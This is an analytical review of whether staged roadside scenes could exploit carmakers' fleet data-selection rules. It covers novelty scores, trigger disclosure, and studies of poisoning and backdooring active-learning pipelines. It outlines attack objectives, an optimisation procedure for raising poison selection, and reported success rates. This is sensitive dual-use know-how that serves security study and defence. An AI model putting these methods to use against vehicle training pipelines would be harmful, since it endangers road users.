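Novelty scores compare a scene with the collection instead of testing the model's answer. In a design by Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, the car cuts each object out of the camera frame, shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels and uses a ready-trained image network to turn it into 2,560 features. The score is

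N = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the new object's list of features and μ is the average list for the objects recorded so far. The covariance Σ describes how much each feature usually varies and how the features vary together. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance, in which a difference counts for more if the feature seldom varies.

Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An object that differs from the average by 2 in only the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. One that differs by 2 in only the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. With a threshold of 9, the car would record only the second object. It would then update μ and Σ, which would lower the score of the next similar object.

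The score falls as the staged scene's share of the collection grows, so a larger collection takes more copies to bring it down. Suppose the score uses one feature with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the threshold is 25, and a staged scene has the value 10. Its first score is 100. If the maker holds 100 clips, a single copy cuts the score to about 50. If it holds 100,000, the same cut takes about a thousand copies, and the fleet would keep recording the scene until the collection held nearly 3,000, or about 3% of the total. The falling score therefore protects a maker with a huge collection less than one might expect.

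Those copies would also increase the variance. A genuine scene with the value 6 would have scored 36 at the start, enough for the car to keep it. After the 3,000 staged copies, it would score about 9, and the car would discard it. A system with thousands of features would be much messier than this example, but the arithmetic suggests that staging could reduce what a fleet collects as well as add to it.

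Reis and colleagues tested their score on German traffic signs, with streams that repeated the same images up to sixteen times. In one example, the filter kept all of the first 78 frames. By frame 8,743 it was discarding more than it kept, and from frame 52,984 on it rejected everything. These repeats were exact copies, whereas cars passing a staged scene would record it from different positions and in different light, so the filter would probably keep accepting it for longer. The method handled 32 frames a second with 64 new objects in each, but on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

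A second design replaces the threshold with a probability. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, calculate the chance of keeping an image as

ψ = 1 − κ exp(−d²/2).

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, not squared, and κ is a factor that rises to 1 as the system gathers enough data to trust its estimate. Once κ reaches 1, an image at the average has no chance of selection, one at a distance of 1 has a 39% chance, and one at a distance of 2 has an 86% chance. The estimate includes every image the car sees, even those it discards. A staged scene would therefore lose its novelty even if the car did not keep it, whereas the traffic-sign filter learns only from the objects it records.

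Reis and colleagues also tried a rule meant to produce an even spread while ignoring everything beyond a set distance. It kept 877 of 6,000 artificial data points, while the formula above kept 3,353. The distance limit would exclude a very strange staged scene, but it would also exclude a rare real one, and they acknowledge that the rule may miss valuable data.

They then ran the first formula on images from a 20-minute drive to balance the number of vehicles per image. It kept 817 of 1,356 images, a 39.8% reduction, and improved the balance by 25.9%. They did not train a model on the selected images. Vehicle count was the only feature, so a frame with nine cars and a sofa in the road would have scored the same as any other frame with nine cars. Novelty always depends on which features the maker measures, which an outsider doesn't know.

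Reis and colleagues had warned that triggers with a fixed notion of "normal" keep firing on repeats. Lindberg (2026) measured a related problem in *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University. Lindberg used 2,000 pictures of city streets in daylight to set a Mahalanobis filter to accept 20% of frames, then ran it on a long stream of European driving without updating the reference. The filter accepted 77% of the frames overall and nearly all of those recorded at night. A filter that accepts so many frames is barely selective, so a staged scene would get through along with most other frames.

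When Lindberg refreshed the reference data regularly, the acceptance rate jumped to between 50% and 80% at the sharpest changes of scene and then fell again. It stayed above zero even on long stretches of similar road, because each refresh reset the threshold so that the most unusual fifth of the reference data would pass.

The share of frames the filter accepted also depended on which earlier frames it stored. One version stored only the latest accepted frames, and another stored a random sample of all frames accepted so far. On city streets at dusk and at night, the first version accepted 23–29% of frames and the second 34–44%. When the stream later reached main urban roads at dusk and at night, the first still accepted about 20%, but the second only 5–7%. A filter that stores only recent frames could count a staged scene as novel again once newer frames had replaced it.

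### What selection has gained on driving data

Rules designed around driving decisions give the best results. Lu and colleagues used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes, and trained their planner on labels for only part of it. The table shows the planner's average distance from the human path and its collision rate.

| Training data | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
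|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.70 m | 0.25% |
| 30%, chosen at random | 0.78 m | 0.37% |
| 30%, chosen mainly by divergence | 0.70 m | 0.35% |
| 30%, chosen by the full method | 0.68 m | 0.21% |

All the selected sets except the random one began with a batch balanced by weather, light, manoeuvre and speed. Selecting further scenes by divergence brought the planned paths closer to the human ones but did little to reduce collisions. The full method adds a score for how close the car's planned path comes to other road users, and another for uncertainty about where they will go. A planner trained on 30% of the scenes was still clearly worse at recognising objects and predicting their movements than one trained on everything. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that selecting scenes by features of the whole scene gave better planning than Lu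 and colleagues' method, with fewer labels.

Dimlioglu and colleagues matched the performance of full training with 42% fewer samples. Compared with other selection methods, entropy among them, theirs needed up to 82% less additional data. It sorts clips into groups, for example by city, and uses small trial runs to estimate how much n extra clips from a group would improve the planner:

ΔU(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ)).

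The constant a is the most the group can contribute, and τ sets how quickly the benefit runs out. If τ is 1,000, after 3,000 clips the next one adds only about 5% as much as the first. Unlike uncertainty and novelty, this measures usefulness directly.

Evidence for novelty scores is weaker. In the traffic-sign experiment, discarding 10% of the images raised test accuracy from 42% to 44%. When the stream contained eight copies of every image, the filter could discard over 90% of them without harm, though discarding too many made the model collapse. The classifier was tiny and got more than half of the signs wrong even at its best, so the result is weak evidence about a production model.

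Lindberg's test is closer to what a fleet does, and its gains are small. He compared each filter with a random choice of about the same number of frames. The four main refreshed versions beat random selection by 0.0007 to 0.0067 in mean average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 1 and was around 0.24 here. The smallest gain is within the variation between runs. The frozen filter did slightly worse than random, and training on every frame beat all the main refreshed versions. Lindberg considers coverage the main benefit, because the filter reliably picks frames from conditions the detector has rarely encountered.

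### Odd scenes with nothing to teach

Reis and colleagues, in their work on plain-language triggers, say that a scene's relevance depends on the task and that many selection methods wrongly equate relevance with being anomalous. A scene is worth learning from if the right response is clear and the current model would get it wrong, and a high score guarantees neither. Straw bales across a motorway lane meet both conditions. A raindrop on the lens may produce high entropy, but nobody labelling the image can tell what is behind it. A large sculpture on a roundabout may be novel in every feature, yet the car already drives past it correctly. Divergence triggers also produce false alarms, such as when a driver pulls over to answer the phone.

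A carmaker can check whether a scene resembles any others. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) distinguishes novelty, which is difference from the labelled data, from representativeness, which is similarity to the rest of the unlabelled pool. A sculpture recorded once by one car is novel but not representative. If two hundred cars record it, the pool contains two hundred similar clips and the sculpture starts to look representative. Repeated staging could therefore defeat this check unless the carmaker first groups clips by location.

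Combining scores works better. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a driving-simulation challenge, describes how its team picked 1,400 additional clips from a labelled set of about 10,000. They looked for kinds of driving missing from their data, for novelty, and for similarity to scenes where their model had failed. They also inspected clips by eye to find rare cases. If a maker required both novelty and similarity to a known failure, it would probably reject the sculpture, because no car has trouble with it.

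A staged scene would pass such a combined rule only if it were unfamiliar and also resembled something the model handles badly. Training on that scene with correct labels might well improve the model, and an attacker would then have to rely on whatever else was in the frame.

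## What an outsider can learn about the triggers

To choose a good scene to stage, an attacker needs to know what triggers an upload from the maker's cars. Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know about a system. Here, a white-box attacker has both the selection rule and the model behind it, and can calculate a scene's score without testing it on a road. A grey-box attacker knows the rule and can observe scores, or at least whether a car kept the clip, but does not have the model's weights. A black-box attacker can observe only how the cars behave as they drive past.

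The invented tyre classifier has a threshold of 0.5. A white-box attacker could work out from a photograph that a coil of hose scores 0.65 and passes. A grey-box attacker would have to put the hose in front of a car and read the score. A black-box attacker would have to guess that the maker wants tyres, and would never find out whether the guess was right.

An outsider may learn a trigger's category (such as tyres), its threshold (such as 0.5) or the live configuration, meaning the rules cars are running today. Public sources mostly give the category.

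### Notices, patents and talks

The easiest way to learn about the triggers is to read what makers publish. BMW scheduled its collection programme to start on 1 April 2026, first in Germany and then across the European Economic Area. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* lists the four models covered (the iX3, i3, 7 Series and X5, with recent software) and gives examples of upload triggers. A car records up to 120 seconds of video when its emergency-brake assistant issues a warning, brakes or detects a near miss, or when the car detects an obstacle such as a lost object or a wild animal. BMW does not publish how close a near miss has to be or what confidence level an obstacle detection must reach.

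BMW also explains in the notice that it records each car's exact position partly to avoid recording the same place twice. This matters more than the list of triggers to anyone thinking of leaving an object beside a road for a week. BMW does not specify whether the car or the server checks for duplicates.

Volkswagen's public material is similar. Besides the three motion triggers, the group's announcement of the programme's European extension mentions situations that interest its engineers, such as junctions near primary schools and busy supermarket car parks. Tesla discloses less. Its *Data Provision Disclosure* states that fleet-learning clips may be several megabytes each and that Tesla collects them "only in limited scenarios", but it does not list the scenarios.

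Information about broad trigger categories goes out of date slowly. BMW is unlikely to stop using emergency braking as a trigger, but it could change the threshold at any time without editing the notice.

Patents take more effort to read, but they reveal a system's design. The application for Tesla's trigger classifier became public in March 2020, 18 months after the first filing. In it, Karpathy describes many optional settings, such as limiting a car to collecting images at most once every 30 minutes. Other conditions depend on how long the car has been driving or whether the driver has just switched off an automated driving feature. An outsider can't tell which options Tesla chose. The description of the general design may stay accurate for years, even though the design lets engineers replace the classifiers within minutes.

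Engineering talks reveal more about the actual triggers. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) lists some of the 200-odd upload triggers that Karpathy described that June. They included mismatches between cameras or between the cameras and the radar, tunnel entrances and exits, and cars with objects on top. Tesla spent four months developing the set. If its seven rounds of retuning all fell within those months, they averaged about two and a half weeks each, so a threshold that was correct on the day of a talk might have changed within the month.

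Dynamically Typed jokingly suggested a 222nd trigger, for inactive traffic lights on the back of a moving truck. Guessing triggers from known mistakes is reasonable, because drivers post their cars' mistakes online and a maker will often want more examples of a widely seen one. Such a guess is out of date once the maker has fixed the problem.

### What people can request

Owners in the European Union can also request data under the Data Act, an EU law on connected products that gives a car's user a right to data that the car generates. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025), makers have to share raw and lightly processed data, such as raw camera images, steering angle, speed and acceleration. They do not have to share information that complex software derives from it, which generally includes object detection, risk assessment and emergency-braking data.

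A trigger classifier's score looks like derived information, so an owner might have a right to the picture of a tyre but not to its score of 0.70, let alone the threshold. The Commission also excludes data that the car deletes immediately after processing and that nobody can retrieve. This exclusion probably covers most scenes that fire no trigger. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

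Clips on a maker's server seem easier for an owner to claim, because the Commission treats data sent to the maker as readily available. But the maker may no longer know whose clip it is. Tesla tells customers that it does not link shared camera recordings to them or their cars, and so cannot supply the recordings on request, except after a safety event such as a collision. BMW's cars delete a clip once they have uploaded it, and BMW removes the vehicle's identification number from its servers shortly afterwards. The Commission's guidance does not cover owners whose clips the maker can no longer identify.

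Tesla also reserves the right to add restrictions where trade secrets are involved. It forbids companies that receive data on an owner's behalf from reverse engineering its proprietary features or developing competing products. Even a successful request can take up to 30 days, so the answer could describe triggers that are a month old.

People outside the car have a separate right under EU privacy law to ask what a company holds about them. To find a scene, BMW needs the place, time and type of situation. Volkswagen asks for the place and time in its *Privacy Policy for the Research, Development, Testing, And Validation*, which covers specially marked test vehicles. For customers' cars, Volkswagen says it cannot connect recordings to a person without further information (*Databeskyttelseserklæring til udvikling af køresystemer til forbedring af den generelle trafiksikkerhed*, a Danish version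 of its policy).

Someone who had staged a scene and stood in it would know all these details, so they could in theory use the right to check whether a car kept the clip. This is a poor method because BMW's cars blur faces as far as possible before uploading, and the company warns that it may be unable to identify the person even with the extra details. The request would also link the person's name to the staged scene.

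### What owners have found in their own cars

Examining a car takes more skill than filling in a form, but it has revealed more. The best-known findings concern Tesla, and many date from 2017. In May of that year, the company announced that it had begun collecting short video clips from cars with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. A Model S owner then posted a chart from his home router that, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot data*, showed the car uploading more and more over time. The owner knew from Tesla's announcement that cars were uploading clips, but the router measured only the volume of data, so the chart couldn't show what the clips contained or which rule had triggered the upload.

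Other owners examined their cars' logs and found, after a later update, that Tesla had added fields for road type, speed through curves, and drivers overriding the automatic steering, according to Teslarati. Some values may always have been zero, and the owners could not tell whether Tesla was already using the fields or had only prepared them.

One owner gained access to Autopilot's debugging mode and saw what the car sent. A snapshot contained ten stills from each of seven cameras, ten seconds of images at 30 frames a second from two front cameras, and radar data (Electrek, 2018). The car sent these snapshots "sporadically and seemingly at random", so even someone who could see the uploads had not worked out what triggered them.

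In November 2017, a Tesla owner known as verygreen found that Tesla had requested images labelled "construction" from his car, and that the rule for collecting them had been triggered that day. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* (2017) took this as a sign that Tesla's network could recognise construction zones. On the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, verygreen listed other labels in the requests, including confusing lanes, slopes and barriers. He also found a rule limited to one vehicle model, which he thought explained why his car had not logged two collision warnings.

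He knew the names of live rules and could see when one fired, which is close to grey-box knowledge. But this knowledge went out of date almost at once. He later wrote on Tesla Motors Club that the requests on his car had been limited to 23 hours. On another test drive, he managed to set off only a few of the slope rules. Their labels did not tell him what the network would count as a match, and he was confused that images counted as "slope up" often had a downward slope in them too.

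Later findings are less detailed. Armstrong reports in *Tesla Applies Autopilot-Style Feedback to Other Systems With Dynamic Triggers* that a hacker called greentheonly found similar triggers for other parts of the car, such as the entertainment system. These were dormant at first and then active only selectively, so a trigger found in a car's software may not be running.

A lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash produced better evidence of an upload. Tesla said it could not find the crash data. According to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. A car can evidently keep proof that an upload arrived, at least after a crash, but it is less clear whether it does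 so for an ordinary training clip.

Open-source driving software is much easier to inspect. Comma.ai publishes the code of openpilot, its driver-assistance system, including the part that records and uploads drives, and users can look at their own drives online. A reader can learn the device's current rules and follow published changes, but cannot see everything that happens to the recordings on the company's servers. Openpilot's code doesn't show what rules a Tesla or a BMW uses. But if a maker builds its rules on public models such as YOLO and CLIP, an outsider could test a photograph on the same model at home.

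### No answer from the car

Someone at the roadside cannot see whether a passing car has saved a clip. If a staged scene produces no uploads, the driver may not have agreed to share data, the car may be the wrong model, the trigger rule may have expired, or the score may have fallen just short of the threshold. The observer cannot tell these causes apart, or even tell failure from success, and so has no way to improve the scene. Researchers have measured how much this kind of ignorance hinders an attacker, but only with image classifiers.

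An owner can drive past the scene and check whether the car uploads anything. Even so, one car is a poor guide to a fleet. Suppose that an owner sees a 20% chance that the maker is currently collecting shopping trolleys. A car running the trolley rule would catch a trolley nine times out of ten, and a car without it would upload nothing. The owner drives past a trolley and the car stays silent. If every car ran every rule, the chance that the maker was collecting trolleys would now be

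P = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02,

and the owner could give up on trolleys. In Karpathy's example, however, a car runs only about 40% of its stored classifiers at a time. The chance of silence while the maker is collecting trolleys then rises from 0.1 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and

P = (0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8) ≈ 0.14.

The owner has learned very little. The car may not be running the rule, so further drives in it would never bring the figure below 13% unless its set of classifiers changed.

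An upload would be stronger evidence, particularly from a BMW, because the company says its trigger events are rare. But BMW encrypts its clips, so a rise in traffic on a home router would not show whether the car was sending a clip of the trolley or of a near miss from the same trip.

Tesla might also be able to trace repeated tests to one car. *You Should Be Worried About Tesla's Trove of Private Vehicle Data* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that Tesla replaced the vehicle number in trip logs with a random one that could persist for weeks. In theory, someone with access to the logs could link one car's uploads during that time. If Tesla handled training clips the same way, it could notice a car that kept sending pictures of trolleys.

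### Who is likely to know what

| Person | Likely knowledge | Feedback on uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Categories from notices, patents and talks | None |
| Owner | The same, plus upload volumes and perhaps the names of some rules | Sometimes, for one car |
| Competitor | The same for several cars, plus experience of building such systems | From its own test cars, and from any clips the maker shares |
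| Insider | Weights, thresholds and the live configuration, depending on the job | Potentially the whole fleet |

A competitor can buy ten cars and compare them, which would make the lack of a response from any one car less of a problem. It might also receive recordings lawfully. BMW passes clips to development partners and, in individual cases, to other manufacturers, after removing the vehicle's identity and under limits on how they may use the data. A company that received thousands of clips could look for recurring scenes and make a fair guess at the trigger categories, though probably not the thresholds.

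Only an insider is likely to have white-box knowledge, and an insider has less need to stage anything. An engineer who can write upload triggers can make the fleet collect more of a scene that already exists on the road, and one who can edit the dataset doesn't need to collect scenes from the road. An insider who leaks information to an outsider is the bigger danger for staged scenes. A leaked list of categories might stay useful for months, while leaked weights would lose much of their value when the maker retrained the driving network. A list of live rules might be useless by the next day, as it would have been for verygreen's car.

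## Experiments in which attackers got chosen examples selected

An outsider who gets no feedback from the cars cannot tell whether a staged scene scores well. In experiments on image classifiers, attackers have more information because the researchers typically play both attacker and collector. They add altered images to a pool of unlabelled ones as attackers, then act as collectors by using an active-learning rule to pick images from the pool, labelling the picks and retraining the classifier. The poison selection rate is the share of the attacker's images that the rule picks. A rule that picked 1,000 images at random from a pool of 10,000 would pick about 10% of the attacker's images, so an attack on selection has to exceed that rate.

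### Attacks that waste the labelling budget

If a rule picks the examples that the model is least sure of, an attacker can place an example where the model is undecided. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested this on a support vector machine with a straight boundary between two classes. Each example in their first dataset had two features. One class clustered around (2, 0) and the other around (−2, 0), so the best boundary was the vertical axis. The learner started with five labelled examples of each class, then requested one label at a time, always for the example nearest its current boundary.

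The simulated attacker had access to all the learner's information, including the position of the boundary. In each round, it moved copies of existing examples onto the boundary and added the one predicted to help the learner least. The learner selected the example closest to the boundary, so it picked the attacker's every time. After nine requests the boundary had clearly tilted, even though every label was correct, as the label for a staged scene would be. Miller and colleagues believed that an earlier attack, from 2014, had relied on labellers making mistakes.

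Averaged over ten runs, however, the attack reduced accuracy only for the first 15 requests, and then the learner recovered. Correctly labelled examples on the boundary may even have helped to refine it once it was nearly right. The attack delayed learning for much longer on images of handwritten fives and sixes, which have 784 features each. Some of the attacker's images looked like a five and a six on top of each other. A person might have refused to label those, but in the experiment a program supplied the labels.

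Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, assumed a less knowledgeable attacker, but their attack did more damage. They attacked classifiers in which a large pretrained network turns each image into a list of features and a small network, called the head, turns those features into a class. Developers with little data often download the large network and train only the head. The attacker knew which large network the victim used, but nothing about the head or the selection rule.

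For each image x, the attacker searched for a small change δ that minimised

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖,

where f is the large network, μ is a fixed list of features (all zeros in the experiments) and β sets the penalty for visible changes. A person could still recognise the altered pictures of a bird, a horse and a dog, but the large network gave all three nearly the same features. The labels were correct, yet from the head's inputs they looked contradictory. The head stayed uncertain about images with these features, so the entropy rule kept picking more of them.

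Each classifier started with 20 clean examples and picked 500 more from a pool containing 500 poisoned ones. Across six combinations of dataset and head, the rule picked 94.8% of the poisoned examples on average. Clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by about 8 to 1 in two of the combinations and by more than 50 to 1 in the other four. In the worst case, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7%. On the same images, accuracy with a two-layer head instead of a one-layer head fell only from 84.4% to 70.0%.

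Some of this damage came from a lack of useful data. In the worst case, the poisoned images used up the entire labelling budget, leaving the head with 20 normal examples. A carmaker starts with millions of clips, so wasted labels would cost it money without leaving its model untrained. Müller and Böttinger also found that retraining the large network together with the head cancelled the attack, so a carmaker that regularly retrains its whole network may have some protection. A novelty filter built on a frozen public network, like the one Reis and colleagues tried on traffic signs, would lack this protection.

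### Planting a hidden pattern

Both of these attacks lower overall accuracy, which a carmaker would probably notice when testing a new model. A backdoor pattern is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the pattern appears. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) combined a backdoor pattern with an attack on selection. For example, an attacker might add the same faint noise to many photographs of Rottweilers. Labellers correctly label them as Rottweilers, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the noise with that label. The attacker can then add the noise to a picture of something else to make the classifier call it a Rottweiler.

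The noise had to make the classifier unsure enough to select the image, yet remain too faint to bother a labeller. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained a neural network to generate it, using a combined penalty:

L = L_visibility + L_selection.

The visibility term penalised noise that was too strong, or so weak that it had no effect. The selection term depended on the victim's outputs for trial images, and the attackers sent up to about 520,000 of these. The victim selected images with a small margin between the two likeliest classes. In the grey-box version, the attackers saw the victim's probabilities and could penalise a large margin directly. In the black-box version, they saw only the predicted class and took a wrong prediction as a sign that the margin was probably small.

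On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the retrained classifier gave the attacker's label to over 90% of the images carrying the pattern, although poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of its training data. The attackers made the pattern stronger in these images than in the poisoned training images. The black-box attack was less successful on smaller images, averaging 68% on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and 48% on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Using 256 poisoned images in each of two training rounds worked better than using 512 in a single round.

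Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues then brought in human labellers. In June 2020, they set up their own classifier on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that selects images by active learning and sends them to paid workers. SageMaker's default rule selected any image with a margin below 0.5, which included every poisoned image. They mixed 210 poisoned images with 790 clean ones and had three workers label each one. The poisoned images received the attacker's intended label 98.1% of the time, and the clean images received the correct label 99.1% of the time.

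The workers could choose only from five classes and "unsure", and nobody had warned them about tampering. The test also covered only labelling, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues relied on their earlier experiments to show what retraining would do. The test is still good evidence that ordinary labelling does not catch a faint pattern on a correctly labelled image.

### Raising the selection score on purpose

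The clearest measurements of selection itself come from a later attack called ALA. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of a fleet, in which a trained classifier is already in use and its owner selects unfamiliar images for retraining. They blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images until the classifier got each one wrong, producing a pool of about 10,000. In each of ten rounds, the owner picked 1% of the pool, labelled those images and retrained the classifier, labelling a tenth of the pool in all.

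In the main experiment, the attacker could alter 0.5% of the pool, or about 50 images, but could not change any labels. This was a white-box attacker with a copy of the collector's current model. In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. Rank the pool by entropy, using the collector's own model.
2. Go down the ranking and identify images by eye until there are enough from the class that the attacker wants the backdoor pattern to produce.
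3. Make many varied copies of each image, some noisier, blurrier or brighter, and add the backdoor pattern to every copy.
4. Keep the copy with the highest entropy, remove the pattern and start the next round of variation from that copy.

This is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a candidate and keeps the best result. It scores each copy with the pattern already added because the pattern can make the model more certain, which lowers the entropy. In one of the house-number experiments, the entropy rule picked none of the unoptimised poison in its first batch, but picked 62% after 15 rounds of optimisation.

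The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with regular light and dark stripes across the whole image. Attack success is the share of striped test images that the retrained classifier assigned to the attacker's class. A classifier unaffected by the stripes would score about 10%, because one image in ten belongs to that class. The least-confidence rule picks the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

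| Selection rule | Poison selected, no optimisation | Poison selected, 15 rounds | Attack success, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |

With the entropy rule, optimisation raised the poison selection rate from 29.1% to 89.4%, or about 45 of the 50 images. The rule picked them in its first batch of 100, so nearly half of the first images the collector labelled were poison. By the end, poison made up 45 of the 1,000 images selected, about nine times its share of the pool, which random selection would have roughly matched.

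After the first batch, the selection rule picked hardly any more poisoned images. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to retraining, because the attacker had tuned the images to the earlier version of the model.

Most of the benefit came early in the optimisation as well. Five rounds were enough for the entropy rule to pick 75.9% of the poison and for the attack to reach 43.6% success. Ten more rounds raised the selection rate but left success almost unchanged. When Zhi and colleagues forced all the poison into the first batch, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time, so better selection had little more to offer. (The least-confidence rule slightly exceeded this supposed upper limit, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.)

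The collector would have had trouble noticing the attack from ordinary accuracy figures, because accuracy on clean images from the difficult pool was about 55% with or without poison. It is less clear whether labellers would have noticed the stripes. Zhi and colleagues call them imperceptible, but the correct labels came from the dataset, not from people looking at the images. The stripes had an amplitude of 50, about a fifth of the range if brightness was on the common scale from 0 to 255.

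### Selected images that teach nothing

Getting selected did not guarantee that the attack would work. Zhi and colleagues also tried a different backdoor pattern, a small mark that is hard to see, on images of house numbers. The entropy rule picked 100% of the optimised poison, but attack success stayed at 10%, as if there had been no backdoor pattern.

The striped pattern had the opposite result on the same dataset. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the pool, random selection picked only 11% of the poisoned examples, yet the attack succeeded 84.4% of the time. Entropy selection picked 86.2% of them, and success rose to 94.0%. The paper's abstract gives 94% as the highest success rate, but an attacker could have achieved most of that without exploiting the selection rule. On pictures of clothing, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, entropy selection again picked 86.2% of the poisoned examples,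 but the attack succeeded only 29.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% under random selection.

Manipulating selection makes poisoning much more effective on CIFAR-10, but that dataset is a favourable case. The other datasets show that the effect of a selected image depends heavily on what it contains. Even an attacker whose staged scenes were reliably uploaded could therefore infer little from that about what the driving model had learned.

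*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, suggests one reason why selected images can make poor poison. Mendez added backdoor patterns and wrong labels to some of the images that a collector had already picked. The attack worked best on the images the model had been most certain about and worst on those it had been least certain about. Clean-label poisoning may behave differently, but if it doesn't, the images that are easiest to get selected are also the least effective at teaching the backdoor pattern.

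### Why margin selection resisted better

ALA was much less successful against margin selection, which picked 35.5% of the optimised poison on CIFAR-10. Zhi and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is probably because their algorithm maximises entropy whichever rule the collector uses, and an image with high entropy can still have a wide margin.

Suppose that one image gets a probability of 0.40 for cat, with the other 0.60 spread evenly over nine classes. Its entropy is 2.87 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, but its margin is 0.33, which is large. A second image gets 0.49 for cat and 0.48 for dog, with the remaining 0.03 spread evenly over eight classes. Its entropy is only 1.25 bits, but its margin is 0.01. ALA would choose the first image, and so would a collector that used entropy. A collector that used least confidence would also choose it, because 0.40 is lower than 0.49,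 which fits the high selection rate for that rule. A collector that used the margin would choose the second image.

If this explanation is right, margin selection did well because the attacker was targeting a different score. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues targeted the margin, a margin rule selected their images. A carmaker would therefore gain little from switching to margin selection if attackers knew about the switch. Keeping its rule secret would help more, though Müller and Böttinger's attacker succeeded without knowing the rule.

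### Asking the model or guessing at it

Zhi and colleagues also tested the attack when the attacker lacks the collector's model and has to tune the images on a substitute. Some substitutes had a different design, and others differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In both cases, the poison selection rate and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. Standard methods for making attacks carry over between models, such as tuning on several models at once, did not help. Images with high entropy for one model often had low entropy for another, even when the two models were about equally accurate.

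Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' black-box attack did work without access to the model's weights, but their attackers could query the victim. They sent it hundreds of thousands of trial images and used its prediction for each to adjust the pattern. Zhi and colleagues' attackers had to guess how the victim would respond, and their guesses were no better than chance. Müller and Böttinger's attackers needed neither the complete model nor its predictions because the victim used a public feature network that they could run themselves.

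An attacker needs a reliable way to find out how the collector's model responds, though not the model's weights. Someone at the roadside has no such way. A car's owner can drive past an object and check for an upload, but at one pass a minute, day and night, 520,000 trials would take almost a year. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that fewer queries are sometimes enough, although the result depends heavily on where the search starts. Even a few thousand passes would take a lot of driving, and the maker could retrain its network before the owner finished.

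The failure with substitutes is good news for makers that select by uncertainty. It is much less reassuring about upload triggers for recognised objects, because a real shopping trolley can set these off without any tuning. Zhi and colleagues left novelty scores to future work, but a sofa on a traffic island is probably unusual in any collection of street scenes, whichever network computes the features. The trolley and sofa examples are inferences from how the rules work, since none of these experiments used real objects.

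### Driving data and the newest work

Mendez's thesis includes the closest test to driving, on a public set of German traffic signs. Mendez compared poisoning images before selection with poisoning them after the collector had picked them. Only the first case resembles staging, because an outsider's scene has to go through selection. Poisoning before selection worked less reliably. On the traffic signs, the success rate rose later and varied more from round to round. On handwritten digits, one backdoor pattern succeeded between about 60% and 100% of the time when Mendez added it before selection, but almost always when it was added afterwards.

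Even this comparison favoured the attacker, because the collector labelled 22,500 of the 31,024 signs in the pool over 15 rounds. Random selection would have picked nearly three-quarters of the poison too. Carmakers keep a far smaller share of what their cameras record. Mendez also tried clean-label poisoning, but only on images that the collector had already picked. It did worse on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, probably because there are 43 kinds of sign and few of the picked images showed the kind that the attack needed.

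Other studies use poisoned data that looks much more like real driving, but they put it straight into the training set. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of other vehicles as the backdoor pattern. In one test, two vehicles passing at the same time were meant to make the driving agent suddenly turn left. Two real drivers could perform that manoeuvre, which makes this pattern more practical than faint noise. But the recordings also have to teach the car to turn left, and an outsider cannot add that to another driver's clip. In tests of different amounts, poisoned data made up 10% to 40% of the total, and larger amounts also harmed the agent's normal driving.

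*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that predict the next frames of a driving video. Its poisoned clips show an oncoming delivery rider in yellow for four frames, then the same road without the rider for four more. A model trained on enough of these clips may predict a clear road when a rider is approaching. The attacker makes the clips by digitally inserting the rider into ordinary footage. An attacker could not stage them on a real road, because a real rider would not disappear between one frame and the next.

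*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026) similarly altered three-dimensional lidar scans in a public driving dataset, in one version by deleting half the points from each poisoned file, and then retrained a classifier on the result. The attacker edits stored files, so the poisoned data doesn't have to get past an upload trigger or selection rule. A wider review, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists injection, deletion, alteration, false labels and interference with the data pipeline as ways to poison a vehicle's training data. A staged scene would count as injection, but the review doesn't list it separately.

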